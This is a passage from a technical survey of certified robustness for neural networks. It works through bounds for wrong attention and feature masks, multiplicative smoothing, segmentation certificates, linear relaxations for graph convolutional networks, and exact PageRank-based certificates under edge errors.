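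Castin and colleagues also measured how fast the output changes near real inputs, using excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, more slowly than the $\sqrt n$ of the bound, but it grew like $\sqrt n$ on inputs they constructed. In the trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew even faster, apparently because longer texts also had larger feature vectors. These measurements concern tiny changes around particular texts, so they cannot certify anything about larger changes.

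None of these bounds applies to a wrong attention mask, because hiding a position sets its score to minus infinity, which no finite change in the features can do.

### Hiding or showing the wrong entry

Suppose the correct mask lets a position use $n$ entries, but the received mask hides entry $k$, which should have had the weight $p_k$. The remaining weights keep their proportions and grow by the factor $1/(1-p_k)$. If $o$ is the correct output and $o'$ the output with the entry hidden, then

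$$o=p_kv_k+(1-p_k)\,o',\qquad\text{so}\qquad o-o'=p_k\,(v_k-o').$$

When a mask wrongly hides an entry, the attention output changes from $o$ to $o'$. The size of the change is exactly the entry's original weight times the distance between its value vector and $o'$. For example, if an entry with value 5 has weight 0.3 and the others average 1, the correct output is 2.2 and hiding the entry lowers it to 1, a change of $0.3\times4$. The same formula applies when the mask wrongly shows an entry, but then $o$ is the received output and $o'$ is the correct one.

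If all scores lie between $-S$ and $S$, the weight is largest when entry $k$ has the score $S$ and all others have $-S$:

$$p_k\le\frac{e^{2S}}{e^{2S}+n-1}.$$

For $n=11$ this limit is 0.09 at $S=0$, 0.42 at $S=1$ and 0.85 at $S=2$. If no value vector is longer than $B$, the output changes by at most $2Bp_k$. At $S=0$ all weights are equal, so the bound is the same as for an averaging network. When $S>0$, attention is more fragile than averaging because it can concentrate weight on a few entries. At $S=1$, one of 11 entries can matter as much as one of two or three in an average.

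Given the size of $\|A\|R^2$, scores in BERT and GPT-2 could in principle reach 100 or more, which makes the general limit practically 1. The actual weights for a particular input give a much tighter limit. The network has already computed the weight of any entry that the mask may wrongly show, but if the mask may wrongly hide an entry, the missing score has to be computed first, which requires the features of the hidden position.

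When the mask hides several entries, $p_k$ becomes their total weight and $v_k$ their weighted average. With three hidden entries out of 11, the total weight is at most 0.27 at $S=0$ and 0.73 at $S=1$. A mask may also wrongly hide some entries and wrongly show others. Let $a$ be the total weight of the wrongly shown entries in the received computation, and $b$ the total weight that the wrongly hidden entries would have in the correct computation. The change is at most $2B\max(a,b)$, so the bound depends on the larger of the two weights rather than their sum.

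These results are exact or nearly so for one layer. The difficulty comes from later layers, where the features already differ and the fixed-mask Lipschitz constant multiplies that inherited error. Under the causal bound above, with $\|V\|=1$, an error of $0.01R$ entering a second layer could grow to $17R$, when no error can exceed $20R$. Some graph networks rescale their attention scores to keep the Lipschitz constant small.

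### Averaging over random masks

One wrong entry in a feature mask can change an ordinary image classifier's prediction. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) show a photograph of a goldfish that a Vision Transformer recognises from a quarter of the image's area. When they reveal one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels, the prediction becomes "axolotl". They study such masks as explanations, meant to mark the part of an input that determines a prediction. An explanation is stable if revealing more of the input leaves the prediction unchanged.

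Their method replaces the classifier with an average. Let $h$ be any classifier with scores between 0 and 1, $x$ the input and $\alpha$ the mask. The smoothed classifier hides further features at random, keeping each one with probability $\lambda$, and averages the scores:

$$g(x,\alpha)=\mathbb E_s\,h(x\odot\alpha\odot s),\qquad \Pr[s_i=1]=\lambda,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose two masks $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ differ in one entry. With probability $1-\lambda$ the random mask $s$ hides that feature anyway, and $h$ receives the same input in both cases. Otherwise its score can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most $\lambda$. If the masks differ in $r$ entries, the probability that $s$ keeps at least one of them is at most $\lambda r$, and therefore

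$$|g(x,\alpha)-g(x,\alpha')|\le\lambda r.$$

With $\lambda=1/8$, three wrong entries move a score by at most 0.375. If the entries of $s$ are independent, this limit falls to $1-(7/8)^3$, or about 0.33. The label cannot change if the margin exceeds twice the limit, which is 0.75 in general and about 0.66 with independent entries. Since no margin exceeds 1, the certified radius $m/(2\lambda)$ is at most $1/(2\lambda)$, or four entries for $\lambda=1/8$. With independent entries the radius can reach five, but only for margins above 0.97.

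The proof makes no assumption about $h$, so the network can have any depth. It also holds for any value of the affected feature, so the bound covers a measurement wrongly marked as missing, even if its value is unknown, and a recorded value that is completely wrong. The attention formula above can't do this because it requires the hidden value vector.

If the mask entries were independent, calculating the average exactly would take $2^n$ evaluations of $h$. Xue and colleagues avoid this by using masks whose entries depend on each other. In effect, they assign each feature at random to one of 64 positions on a dial and rotate a window that covers a share $\lambda$ of the dial. For each of the 64 rotations, $h$ sees only the features inside the window. Every feature is visible in exactly a share $\lambda$ of the rotations. The proof relies only on this property, so 64 evaluations give an exact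 result.

Smoothing methods for images usually add random noise to the pixel values. Adding noise to a mask would turn some of its zeros into other numbers, so features that the mask should hide would enter the computation. The smoothed score for a mask would then no longer match the score for the masked input, and the certificate would not apply to the input the network receives.

Xue and colleagues retrained three models on randomly masked inputs and then smoothed them. Two of the models, a Vision Transformer and the older convolutional network ResNet50, classified ImageNet photographs divided into 64 patches. The third, the language model RoBERTa, was used to classify the sentiment of tweets. Certified radii were larger for nearly complete images than for images with only a quarter of their patches showing. This is plausible, because with $\lambda=1/8$ the classifier receives on average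 eight patches of a nearly complete image but only two when a quarter is showing. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, most clearly for ResNet50, though Xue and colleagues describe the overall loss as small.

The certificates are probably far from tight. At $\lambda=1/8$ they cover changes to at most four of 64 patches, or 6%, whereas attacks on 250 images often failed to change the label even when they altered up to half of the patches. A better attack might have succeeded, so the true radii lie somewhere in between.

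Smoothing has little advantage for a single wrong mask entry if all feature values are known. Switching each of the 64 patches in turn takes about as many evaluations as one smoothed prediction, doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, and is sound and complete. The same search for up to four wrong entries would take 679,120 evaluations.

### Guarantees from sampled masks

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, judge the cost of smoothing more harshly. They write that small values of $\lambda$ significantly reduce accuracy, so the certificates apply to a worse classifier. Their alternative leaves the network unchanged and gives up the worst case. They define the stability rate $\tau_r$ as the share of masks with up to $r$ additional features for which the prediction stays the same, and estimate it by drawing $N$ such masks at random.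 By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ this requires 150 masks, however many features the input has and however large $r$ is.

A second theorem requires fewer samples. If all $N$ sampled masks preserve the prediction and $N\ge\log\delta/\log(1-\varepsilon)$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the masks changes it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of "hard stability", which means that no mask in the set changes the prediction, but the theorem's guarantee is weaker. In their image experiments, the explanation selects 49 of 196 patches. Suppose that revealing one of the other 147 always changes the prediction. For $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the theorem requires 22 samples, and there is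 an 86% chance that none of them includes the harmful patch. The bound on the share of masks still holds, since only one mask in 148 changes the prediction. But the method is not sound for the worst case, whereas testing all 147 patches would find the harmful one.

The sampled guarantees remain informative for much larger changes to the mask than multiplicative smoothing can certify. Jin and colleagues present this as a stronger certificate, but they compare two different quantities. For smoothing, they count the inputs on which no mask in the set changes the label, whereas for sampling they report the share of masks that preserve it. That share can be high even if every input has a few masks that change its label.

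A stability rate can be the right measure for accidental errors if all masks in the set are about equally likely. Scattered sensor failures might roughly meet this condition, but a failure that hides a whole block of neighbouring pixels would not. The method samples only masks that reveal additional features, so testing robustness to wrongly hidden features would also require sampling masks that hide more features.

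Jin and colleagues still recommend mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, which often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Vision Transformer and RoBERTa lost accuracy more gradually than the convolutional networks, perhaps because their original training already involved random masking. Jin and colleagues explain the gain in stability by writing the score as a sum of contributions from sets of features, where each contribution counts only if the whole set is visible. A random mask keeps all features of a set $T$ with probability $\lambda^{|T|}$, so smoothing multiplies the set's contribution by that factor. With $\lambda=0.5$, the contribution of a set of three features shrinks to an eighth of its original size.

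From this they derive that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate from $1-Q/\gamma$ to $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ depends on the contributions and $\gamma$ is the distance of the score from the decision boundary. The comparison uses the same $\gamma$ for both classifiers, although smoothing also changes the scores. If every feature contributes separately and the boundary is at zero, smoothing multiplies the whole score by $\lambda$. The distance to the boundary then shrinks by the same factor as the contributions, so no prediction becomes more or less stable.

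### From an image to a mask to a prediction

Masks often come from another network. For example, a segmentation network may mark a suspected tumour by assigning a class to every pixel, and a second network may then classify only the marked region. Few published certificates appear to cover a second network that receives a wrong segmentation or missing-data mask. Jin and colleagues knew of only one method besides their own, multiplicative smoothing, for certifying stability under changed masks, and both were meant for testing explanations. In principle, though, one can build such a certificate by combining an existing one that limits how many mask entries change with another that limits the effect of that many changes.

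Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, provide the first part. They build a segmentation network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, choosing a convolutional design because standard attention is not Lipschitz. If pixel $\omega$ has the margin $m_\omega$, its class can change only if its scores move by at least $m_\omega/\sqrt2$. An image change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ moves all scores together by at most $L\varepsilon$. Since different pixels have separate scores, the squares add up, and the set $C$ of pixels that change class must satisfy

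$$\sum_{\omega\in C}\rho_\omega^2\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad \rho_\omega=\frac{m_\omega}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The largest possible number of changed pixels is the number of values $\rho_\omega^2$ that can be added, starting from the smallest, while the total stays at most $\varepsilon^2$. If every pixel had $\rho_\omega=0.01$, an image change of length 0.1 could affect at most 100 of them. Bounding all outputs together was a weakness for graph filters, but it helps here because the change cannot be large at every pixel at once.

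On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 77.3% for $\varepsilon=0.17$. Computing the prediction and certificate together took about 0.1 seconds per image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The certificates cover only small changes, since a change of length 0.1 is equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by a tenth of its range. For a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel, the certificate for $\varepsilon=0.1$ guarantees only that an attacker cannot make it miss more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

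Certified pixel accuracy compares the mask with the correct one, which is known only for test images. For a new image, Massena and colleagues instead bound how many pixels can change class relative to the network's own output. A chain built on this bound proves that small changes to the image would not have altered the final prediction. The bound doesn't count pixels that the segmentation network already misclassifies on the unaltered image.

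Suppose the first certificate allows $k$ switched mask entries, and the second network uses multiplicative smoothing. The second network usually receives the image as well as the mask, so the small change in the image also affects it directly. If each score of the classifier $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$ with respect to the image, averaging preserves that constant, and the final label is safe if

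$$m>2\,(L_h\,\varepsilon+\lambda k).$$

With $L_h=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=1/8$, the margin has to exceed 0.45 for one switched entry, 0.7 for two and 0.95 for three.

Treating each pixel as one mask entry makes this condition very hard to meet. If a share $\rho$ of $n$ pixels can be wrong, then $2\lambda\rho n$ must be less than 1, so the classifier receives fewer than $1/(2\rho)$ pixels on average. The Cityscapes result for $\varepsilon=0.1$ leaves up to 18.2% of the pixels wrong, so the classifier would receive fewer than three pixels on average. Even if only 1% could be wrong, it would receive fewer than 50 of about a million.

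Larger patches can solve this problem if errors are rare. Suppose we divide the image into 64 patches of 16,384 pixels each, and the majority of pixels in a patch decides whether the mask shows it. A patch whose pixels all have the same class changes only if at least half of them do. If 1% of all pixels can be wrong, at most one such patch can change, and $\lambda=1/8$ is small enough. Patches on the edge of an object change more easily, since a few pixels may decide the majority. The counting method of Massena and colleagues can account for this by counting, for each patch, the smallest sum of $\rho_\omega^2$ that would reverse its majority.

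Randomized smoothing is another possible first step. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and record how often each pixel receives each class. The method assigns a pixel its most frequent class if that class has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstains. The certificate covers image changes up to a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, this radius is 0.17. Because the method tests up to a million pixels at once, it corrects the tests to keep the probability of any false certificate below a chosen limit.

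Fischer and colleagues report a certified pixel accuracy of up to 88% on Cityscapes. In a comparison by Massena and colleagues, Fischer's method reached 84.8% for $\varepsilon=0.17$, more than the Lipschitz network, but took about 600 times as long. In a chain of certificates, the method also identifies which mask entries are uncertain. The pixels it does not certify form the set $F$ of fragile entries, and the second certificate has to cover only errors among them.

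A chain should pass on the most frequent class for every pixel, even where the method abstains. Fischer and colleagues state that the output for a certified pixel stays the same within the radius, but their proof shows only that no other class becomes the most frequent. If a class has a probability of 0.76, an image change of length 0.1 can lower it to 0.62. The class would still be the most frequent, but the method would abstain because the probability would be below the threshold of 0.75. If the second network treated abstentions as hidden pixels, its mask could change even when every pixel had a certificate.

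## Certificates from linear relaxations and from PageRank

A certificate that uses the particular input and the individual weights, rather than only the weights' norms, can be much tighter than the Lipschitz bounds. The methods in this section calculate which values each hidden unit can take over the perturbation set and propagate this information to the margin.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a unit computes $z=\sum_i w_ix_i$ and each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Let $w_i^+=\max(w_i,0)$ and $w_i^-=\max(-w_i,0)$. Then

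$$\sum_i\left(w_i^+l_i-w_i^-u_i\right)\;\le\; z\;\le\;\sum_i\left(w_i^+u_i-w_i^-l_i\right).$$

ReLU turns the range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(l,0),\max(u,0)]$. Repeating the two steps for every layer gives a range for the margin, and the lower end of that range is the certified bound. This takes little more computation than two ordinary predictions.

Interval propagation is sound, but it doesn't account for different units depending on the same inputs. Let $x$ be a feature that is 0 or 1. One unit receives the input $-1+4x$ and another receives $3-4x$, and the margin is 4 minus the sum of their outputs after ReLU. One of the outputs is always 3 and the other 0, so the margin is always 1. The intervals allow both outputs to be 3 at once, so they give a lower bound of $-2$ on the margin.

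### Replacing ReLU by straight lines

A linear relaxation keeps the connection between a unit's input $z$ and its output $y$. If the range of $z$ does not include both signs, ReLU is already linear there and nothing needs relaxing. Otherwise, one replaces the bent function by the smallest triangle that contains it:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

For an input in $[-1,3]$, the upper line runs from $(-1,0)$ to $(3,3)$ and has slope 3/4. It is exact at both ends and too high in between, with the largest error at $z=0$, where ReLU gives 0 and the line gives 0.75. Doubling the range to $[-2,6]$ doubles this error to 1.5.

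In the example with two units, the upper lines bound the outputs by $3x$ and $3-3x$. These bounds sum to 3 for every $x$, so the relaxation proves that the margin is at least 1, which is the exact value. Drawing the lines still requires a range for each unit, which usually comes from interval propagation.

### Errors in binary features

In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann used this relaxation to build the first certificate for graph convolutional networks. It assumes that the graph is correct and covers errors in binary features, such as words wrongly recorded as present or absent in a paper. A global budget limits the errors to $Q$ entries in total, and a local budget limits them to $q$ per node. A feature mask that wrongly hides a word has the same effect as changing a 1 to a 0, so the certificate covers it too.

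When the graph is fixed, the shift operator is a known matrix and ReLU is the only nonlinear step. Replacing ReLU by its three inequalities and letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Allowing fractional features does not loosen the bound, even though they have no meaning for words. Zügner and Günnemann prove that the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1, so any looseness comes from relaxing ReLU.

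Solving a linear program for every node is slow, so they use its dual, a maximisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin, even if it is not the best one. The dual has a simple interpretation. For each hidden unit with a range of both signs, choose a single lower line $y\ge\omega z$ with a slope $\omega$ between 0 and 1. Then work backwards from the margin. Use the upper line wherever a larger output would reduce the margin, and the lower line wherever it would increase it. The result is a linear function of the features $\tilde X_{nj}$ of the nodes $n$:

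$$m(\tilde X)\;\ge\;\beta+\sum_{n,j}\gamma_{nj}\tilde X_{nj}.$$

Flipping one entry of the received features $X$ lowers the right-hand side by some amount $\Delta_{nj}$, which is set to zero if the flip would raise it. To find the worst case, one sorts these amounts, keeps the $q$ largest at each node, and subtracts the sum of the $Q$ largest that remain. If the right-hand side is 1.2 for the received features and the three most harmful flips lower it by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the margin stays at least 0.2 for any three flips. One repeats the calculation for every rival class.

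The slopes $\omega$ can be optimised for each node, but a default works almost as well. The default makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which gives a slope of 3/4 for the range $[-1,3]$. It lowered the average number of flips that the method could certify by 0.54 on Cora-ML (a version of the Cora citation network with 2,995 papers), 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on Pubmed.

Zügner and Günnemann also use the flips selected in the sorting step as an attack. They apply these flips to the features and run the actual network to see whether the label changes. They tested networks with one hidden layer of 32 units per node, trained in the usual way. With 12 flips, they certified 54% of the labels on Cora-ML and proved about a quarter fragile. On Citeseer they certified only 17% and proved two thirds fragile. On all three data sets and for every $Q$, the certificate and the attack together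 left at most 30% of the nodes undecided.

The local limit was 1% of the number of features, or about 29 flips per paper on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and five on Pubmed. With a total of 12 flips, the limit matters only on Pubmed, where no more than five can fall on the same paper.

### Training with the certificate

The lower bound on the margin is a function of the network's weights that one can differentiate, so training can increase it directly. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty to the usual training objective for every node and every rival class $k$:

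$$\max\left(0,\;M-\underline m_k\right),$$

where $\underline m_k$ is the certified lower bound on the margin over class $k$. The penalty disappears once the bound reaches the target $M$. They set $M=\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ for labelled nodes and $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ for unlabelled ones. With two classes, these targets correspond to probabilities of 90% and 60% in the worst case.

| Data set | Labels certified for 12 flips, before and after | Average certified radius, before and after | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, before and after |
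|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17%, 76% | 6.8, 18.5 | 67%, 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54%, 91% | 16.4, 35.6 | 83%, 83% |
| Pubmed | 15%, 63% | 5.8, 47.6 | 86%, 86% |

Many nodes that were provably fragile before the change in training had a certificate afterwards, so the training did make the network more robust. Some of the increase in certificates may still have come from the network becoming easier to bound.

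The certified shares in the table include wrong predictions. On Citeseer, the network classified about 71% of all papers correctly, including the training papers, but had certificates for 76%, so at least 5% of the papers had a certified wrong prediction. The training method encourages this to some extent, because for unlabelled papers it makes the network's own prediction robust, whether or not it is correct. Zügner and Günnemann chose the lower target for these papers to keep the network from becoming overconfident about them.

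### Polyhedra

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024; published in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2026) later refined this approach using polyhedra, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. The method stores a lower and an upper bound for every hidden value, each a linear function of the input features. The triangle around ReLU has two lower lines, $y=0$ and $y=z$, where $z$ is the input to ReLU, so the method keeps the one that leaves the smaller area. For the range $[-1,3]$, $y=z$ leaves an area of 2 and $y=0$ an area of 6, compared with 1.5 for the full triangle.

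They illustrate the advantage over intervals with a graph of two nodes and one wrong feature. Intervals for the two class scores give a lower bound of $-0.5$ on the margin, while the linear functions give 0.5, which certifies the label. Intervals would also give 0.5 here if one subtracted the weights of the two scores before inserting the ranges. This fix works only after the last ReLU, so intervals still lose the same kind of information in earlier layers.

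Chen and colleagues ran all the methods on the networks that Zügner and Günnemann had trained in the usual way. With ten wrong features, they certified the following shares of labels:

| Data set | Intervals | Dual bound of Zügner and Günnemann | Polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.1% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Cora-ML | 13.7% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Pubmed | 2.2% | 12.9% | 13.6% |

Almost all the improvement comes from replacing intervals with linear functions. The last two columns are close because both methods bound ReLU with one line above and one below, and differ only in the slope of the lower line. For these networks with one hidden layer, the polyhedra method amounts to choosing $\omega=0$ or $\omega=1$ in the dual, so a fully optimised dual with the same ranges would do at least as well. The polyhedra method's practical advantage is speed: it was faster than the dual on Citeseer and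 Cora-ML, and moving from Citeseer to the larger Pubmed network made it about three times slower, compared with more than six times for the dual. It performed about as well as the dual when used for robust training.

One set of errors affects the whole graph, but the tables so far let the errors be different for every paper. A collective certificate limits how many labels a single set of errors can change. Chen and colleagues calculate the certified radius of every node and pass the results to an existing method for collective certificates. On Citeseer, no individual label had a certificate for more than 150 wrong features, but the collective certificate still guaranteed that some labels would stay the same with 1,000. This is possible because errors near one paper are too far from most others to affect them, so no single set of errors can be the worst for all. The collective certificate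 gives the number of labels that stay the same, but not which ones.

### When the graph is uncertain

All these methods assume the graph is known. If edges may be wrong, the entries of the shift operator are unknown too. In the first layer, these entries multiply known features, so the result is still linear in them. From the second layer on, they multiply hidden features that depend on the same edges, so the result is generally no longer linear.

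One can relax a product of two unknowns with linear inequalities as well. Suppose an edge has weight $a$, which is 0 or 1, and brings in a hidden feature $h$ between 0 and 3. The relaxation lets $a$ take any value from 0 to 1 and requires the product $y=ah$ to satisfy

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge h+3a-3,\qquad y\le h,\qquad y\le3a.$$

If $a$ is 0 or 1, these inequalities allow only the correct value of $y$. But if $a=0.5$ and $h=1.5$, they allow anything from 0 to 1.5, although the product $ah$ is 0.75. The relaxation is loose only for half-present edges, which don't exist in any actual graph. These edges can still make the bound much worse, unlike the half-present words in the certificate for features, which were harmless.

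Normalisation adds another difficulty because a single edge changes several entries at once. For example, suppose a network averages over each node and its neighbours, and a node has two links, one of them doubtful. If both links exist, the node, its reliable neighbour and its doubtful neighbour each get the weight 1/3. If the doubtful link does not exist, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Separate ranges for the three entries also allow the weights 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 4/3, and 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which sum to 2/3. If all three nodes have the feature 3, the average is 3 in either graph, but the ranges allow any value from 2 to 4.

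Requiring the weights to sum to 1 would remove this error. A tight relaxation also has to ensure that an edge is present in both directions or in neither, and that every layer uses the same graph. Otherwise, the relaxed problem can combine the worst graph for the first layer with a different worst graph for the second.

Two certificates from 2020 handle uncertain edges, but only for graph convolutional networks. Zügner and Günnemann, in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, treat the task as a bilinear program, which contains products of two unknowns, and tighten the relaxation by splitting the ranges of the unknowns into smaller pieces. In the example above, splitting the range of $h$ in half reduces the largest error from 0.75 to 0.375. Hongwei Jin and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification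 under Topological Attacks*, certify a single label for a whole graph, such as a protein's function. According to *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020), they combine a dual problem with convex envelopes, the tightest convex functions below the ones that make the problem hard.

### Exact worst cases for PageRank models

Bojchevski and Günnemann had found a different solution in 2019. They use an architecture in which the graph enters only once, after all the nonlinear steps. A neural network first calculates class scores $H_{uc}$ for each node $u$ from that node's own features. The final scores are weighted averages of these:

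$$s_c(v)=\sum_u\pi_v(u)\,H_{uc}.$$

The weights $\pi_v(u)$ are personalised PageRank scores. A walker starts at $v$ and at every step either follows a random link, with probability $\alpha$, or jumps back to $v$. The score $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time she spends at $u$. In matrix form, $\pi_v$ is the row for $v$ in $(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1}$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each node's number of outgoing links.

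Let $c$ be the predicted class, $k$ a rival and $r_u=H_{uc}-H_{uk}$ the difference between their scores at node $u$ before averaging. The margin is the average of $r_u$ along the walk, so it is linear in the PageRank scores. It also satisfies a simple equation. If $x_u$ is the margin for a walk that starts at $u$, then

$$x_u=(1-\alpha)\,r_u+\alpha\cdot\left(\text{average of }x_w\text{ over all links from }u\text{ to }w\right).$$

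Finding the worst graph now means solving a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent makes a choice in each state and collects rewards that depend on the states it reaches. The states are the nodes, the rewards are the values $r_u$, and the choice at each node is which of its fragile links to include. An adversary wants to minimize the average reward.

With only local budgets, the choice at one node does not restrict the choice at another, and policy iteration finds the exact optimum. The algorithm solves the equation above for the current graph. At every node $u$, it then selects up to $b_u$ flips of the received links that most lower the average of $x_w$, by adding links to nodes below the current average or deleting links to nodes above it. It repeats both steps on the new graph until the selected flips no longer change.

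Suppose a paper with $r=1$ links to two papers, both with $x=1$, and may have a false link to a paper with $x=-4$. None of them links back to it. With $\alpha=0.5$, its margin is 1. Adding the false link lowers the average over its links to $-2/3$ and the margin to 1/6, so the label stays the same after one flip. A second flip that deletes one of the two original links lowers the average to $-1.5$ and the margin to $-0.25$, which changes the label. With $\alpha=0.85$, the value that Bojchevski and Günnemann normally use, the false link alone lowers the margin to $-0.42$. In their experiments, a smaller $\alpha$ also made many more labels robust and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

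The worst graph depends on the two classes but not on the starting node. Cora-ML has seven classes, which form 42 ordered pairs, so 42 runs of the algorithm are enough to certify all 2,995 papers. With 10,000 fragile links, the algorithm needed a few iterations and a few seconds.

The certificate is sound and complete for directed graphs with local budgets. In an undirected graph, each edge counts as two links, and the algorithm may flip one without the other. The certificate is still sound in this case, but it can fail for a label that no undirected graph in the set would change. With local budgets alone, setting $b_u=1$ for every paper includes every graph with one false citation, which the librarian needs, but also graphs in which every paper has one.

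A global budget would exclude those graphs, but it connects the choices at different nodes, and Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this makes the problem computationally hard. They therefore relax it to a linear program, with variables for how often the walker passes each fragile link in its "on" and "off" states. Counting flips exactly would require quadratic constraints, so the program weights each flip by the traffic at its node divided by the largest traffic the node could have in any permitted graph. If a node could receive 10% of the walker's time but receives only 5%, a flip there counts as half a flip. The relaxed problem may therefore use more flips than the budget allows, which keeps the certificate sound but makes it incomplete.

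### Which models qualify

The PageRank certificate applies only if the margin is linear in the PageRank scores. The main example is $\pi$-PPNP. Label propagation also qualifies. It spreads the known labels along the links without a neural network, so $H$ contains those labels instead of calculated scores. Feature propagation, which applies a linear classifier to features averaged with the same PageRank matrix, qualifies too. Kipf and Welling's network doesn't qualify because it applies ReLU between two rounds of message passing. Networks that calculate attention weights from the features don't qualify either.

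Even $\pi$-PPNP modifies the original PPNP, which uses symmetric normalisation. Bojchevski and Günnemann replaced this with $D^{-1}A$ to obtain PageRank scores. They report similar accuracy for both models, but the certificate covers only the modified one. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, make this objection to Hongwei Jin and colleagues as well. They note that such a proof does not establish whether the original network is robust unless one also bounds the difference between the two normalisations.

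In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments on Cora-ML and Citeseer, $\pi$-PPNP was more robust than label or feature propagation, and all three were more robust to deleted links than to a mixture of additions and deletions. The error budget in these tests depends strongly on degree. A node with $d$ links may have up to $\max(d-11+s,0)$ errors in its links, where $s$ is the strength of the attack. With $s=6$, nodes with five or fewer links can have no errors, and these include most papers, since Cora-ML has fewer than three links per paper on average. With $s=10$, a node can have up to $d-1$ errors. The tests also assume that the links in a minimum spanning tree, a smallest set of links that connects the graph, are correct. A high share of certified nodes in these tests therefore doesn't mean that a typical paper can tolerate several errors.

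Robust training also raised the share of certified nodes here, by around 13% at $s=10$, the strength used in training. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed and false assignments to each class, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training objective.

### Sets that keep track of every edge

Ladner and colleagues verify ordinary graph convolutional networks with several rounds of message passing, allowing errors in both features and edges. They give each uncertain edge $k$ a weight $(1+t_k)/2$ with an unknown $t_k$ between $-1$ and 1, and calculate with polynomials in these unknowns. If an edge affects a degree, two rows of the matrix and three layers, the same $t_k$ appears in all of them. The resulting sets, which they call polynomial zonotopes, can be added and multiplied exactly, so the product of unknown edges and unknown features needs no relaxation.

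The activation function and the normalisation by $1/\sqrt{d}$ still need approximation. The method replaces each with a polynomial and adds a new unknown to cover the largest error. A straight line through the endpoints differs from $1/\sqrt{d}$ by up to 0.010 if $d$ varies from 2 to 3, but by less than 0.0003 if it varies from 10 to 11. Nodes with few connections are therefore harder to verify.

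Sharing unknowns narrows the range considerably in the averaging example. Entry-by-entry ranges allowed an average between 2 and 4, although the correct value was always 3. Approximating $1/d$ by a straight line and keeping the doubtful edge as a single unknown shrinks the range to between 2.85 and 3.13. In an example by Ladner and colleagues with three nodes, two layers and one uncertain edge, the intervals became too wide to include in the plot.

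When the method tracks the unknowns, the number of terms can grow like $h^{3K}$, where $h$ is the number of uncertain edges and $K$ the number of message passing rounds. With three rounds, doubling $h$ can multiply the number of terms by 512. Ladner and colleagues emphasise that this growth is polynomial in $h$, while checking every graph separately means checking $2^h$ graphs. But with three rounds, $2^h$ exceeds $h^9$ only when $h$ is 1 or at least about 52, so the formula alone does not favour their method for values in between. Their method still did better in their measurements, where the time for checking all graphs soon exploded while its own time stayed low. If the number of terms becomes too large, the method can merge some of them, which loosens the bound.

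They tested networks with 64 units per node in each hidden layer, mostly with three rounds of message passing. On Proteins, a collection of 1,113 protein graphs, they verified almost all the cases they tried, allowing errors of up to 0.001 in the normalised features and some uncertain edges. The success rate was lower on Enzymes, a similar collection, possibly because its graphs are smaller and their nodes have fewer links. For larger feature errors, they easily found examples that changed the label, so a better proof method would not have helped. On Cora, they assumed correct features and obtained high verification rates with two and three rounds, although the calculation for one paper had to start with about half of the graph on average.

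As in Bojchevski and Günnemann's tests, a spanning tree of reliable edges kept every graph connected, and the uncertain edges were all already in the graph. The method has no budget limiting how many uncertain edges can be wrong at once, so a certificate has to hold for every combination of them. That suits a database with a short list of doubtful citations. A librarian who suspects one false link but has no such list would have to mark all of Cora's 5,429 citations as uncertain, and the certificate would then have to hold even if none of them existed.

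## Exact verification by constraint solving

A relaxation can fail to certify a label even though no graph in the perturbation set would change it. Exact methods search the set and use bounds only to skip parts that cannot contain a graph that changes the label. If they finish in time, they return either a proof that the label cannot change within the set or a counterexample.

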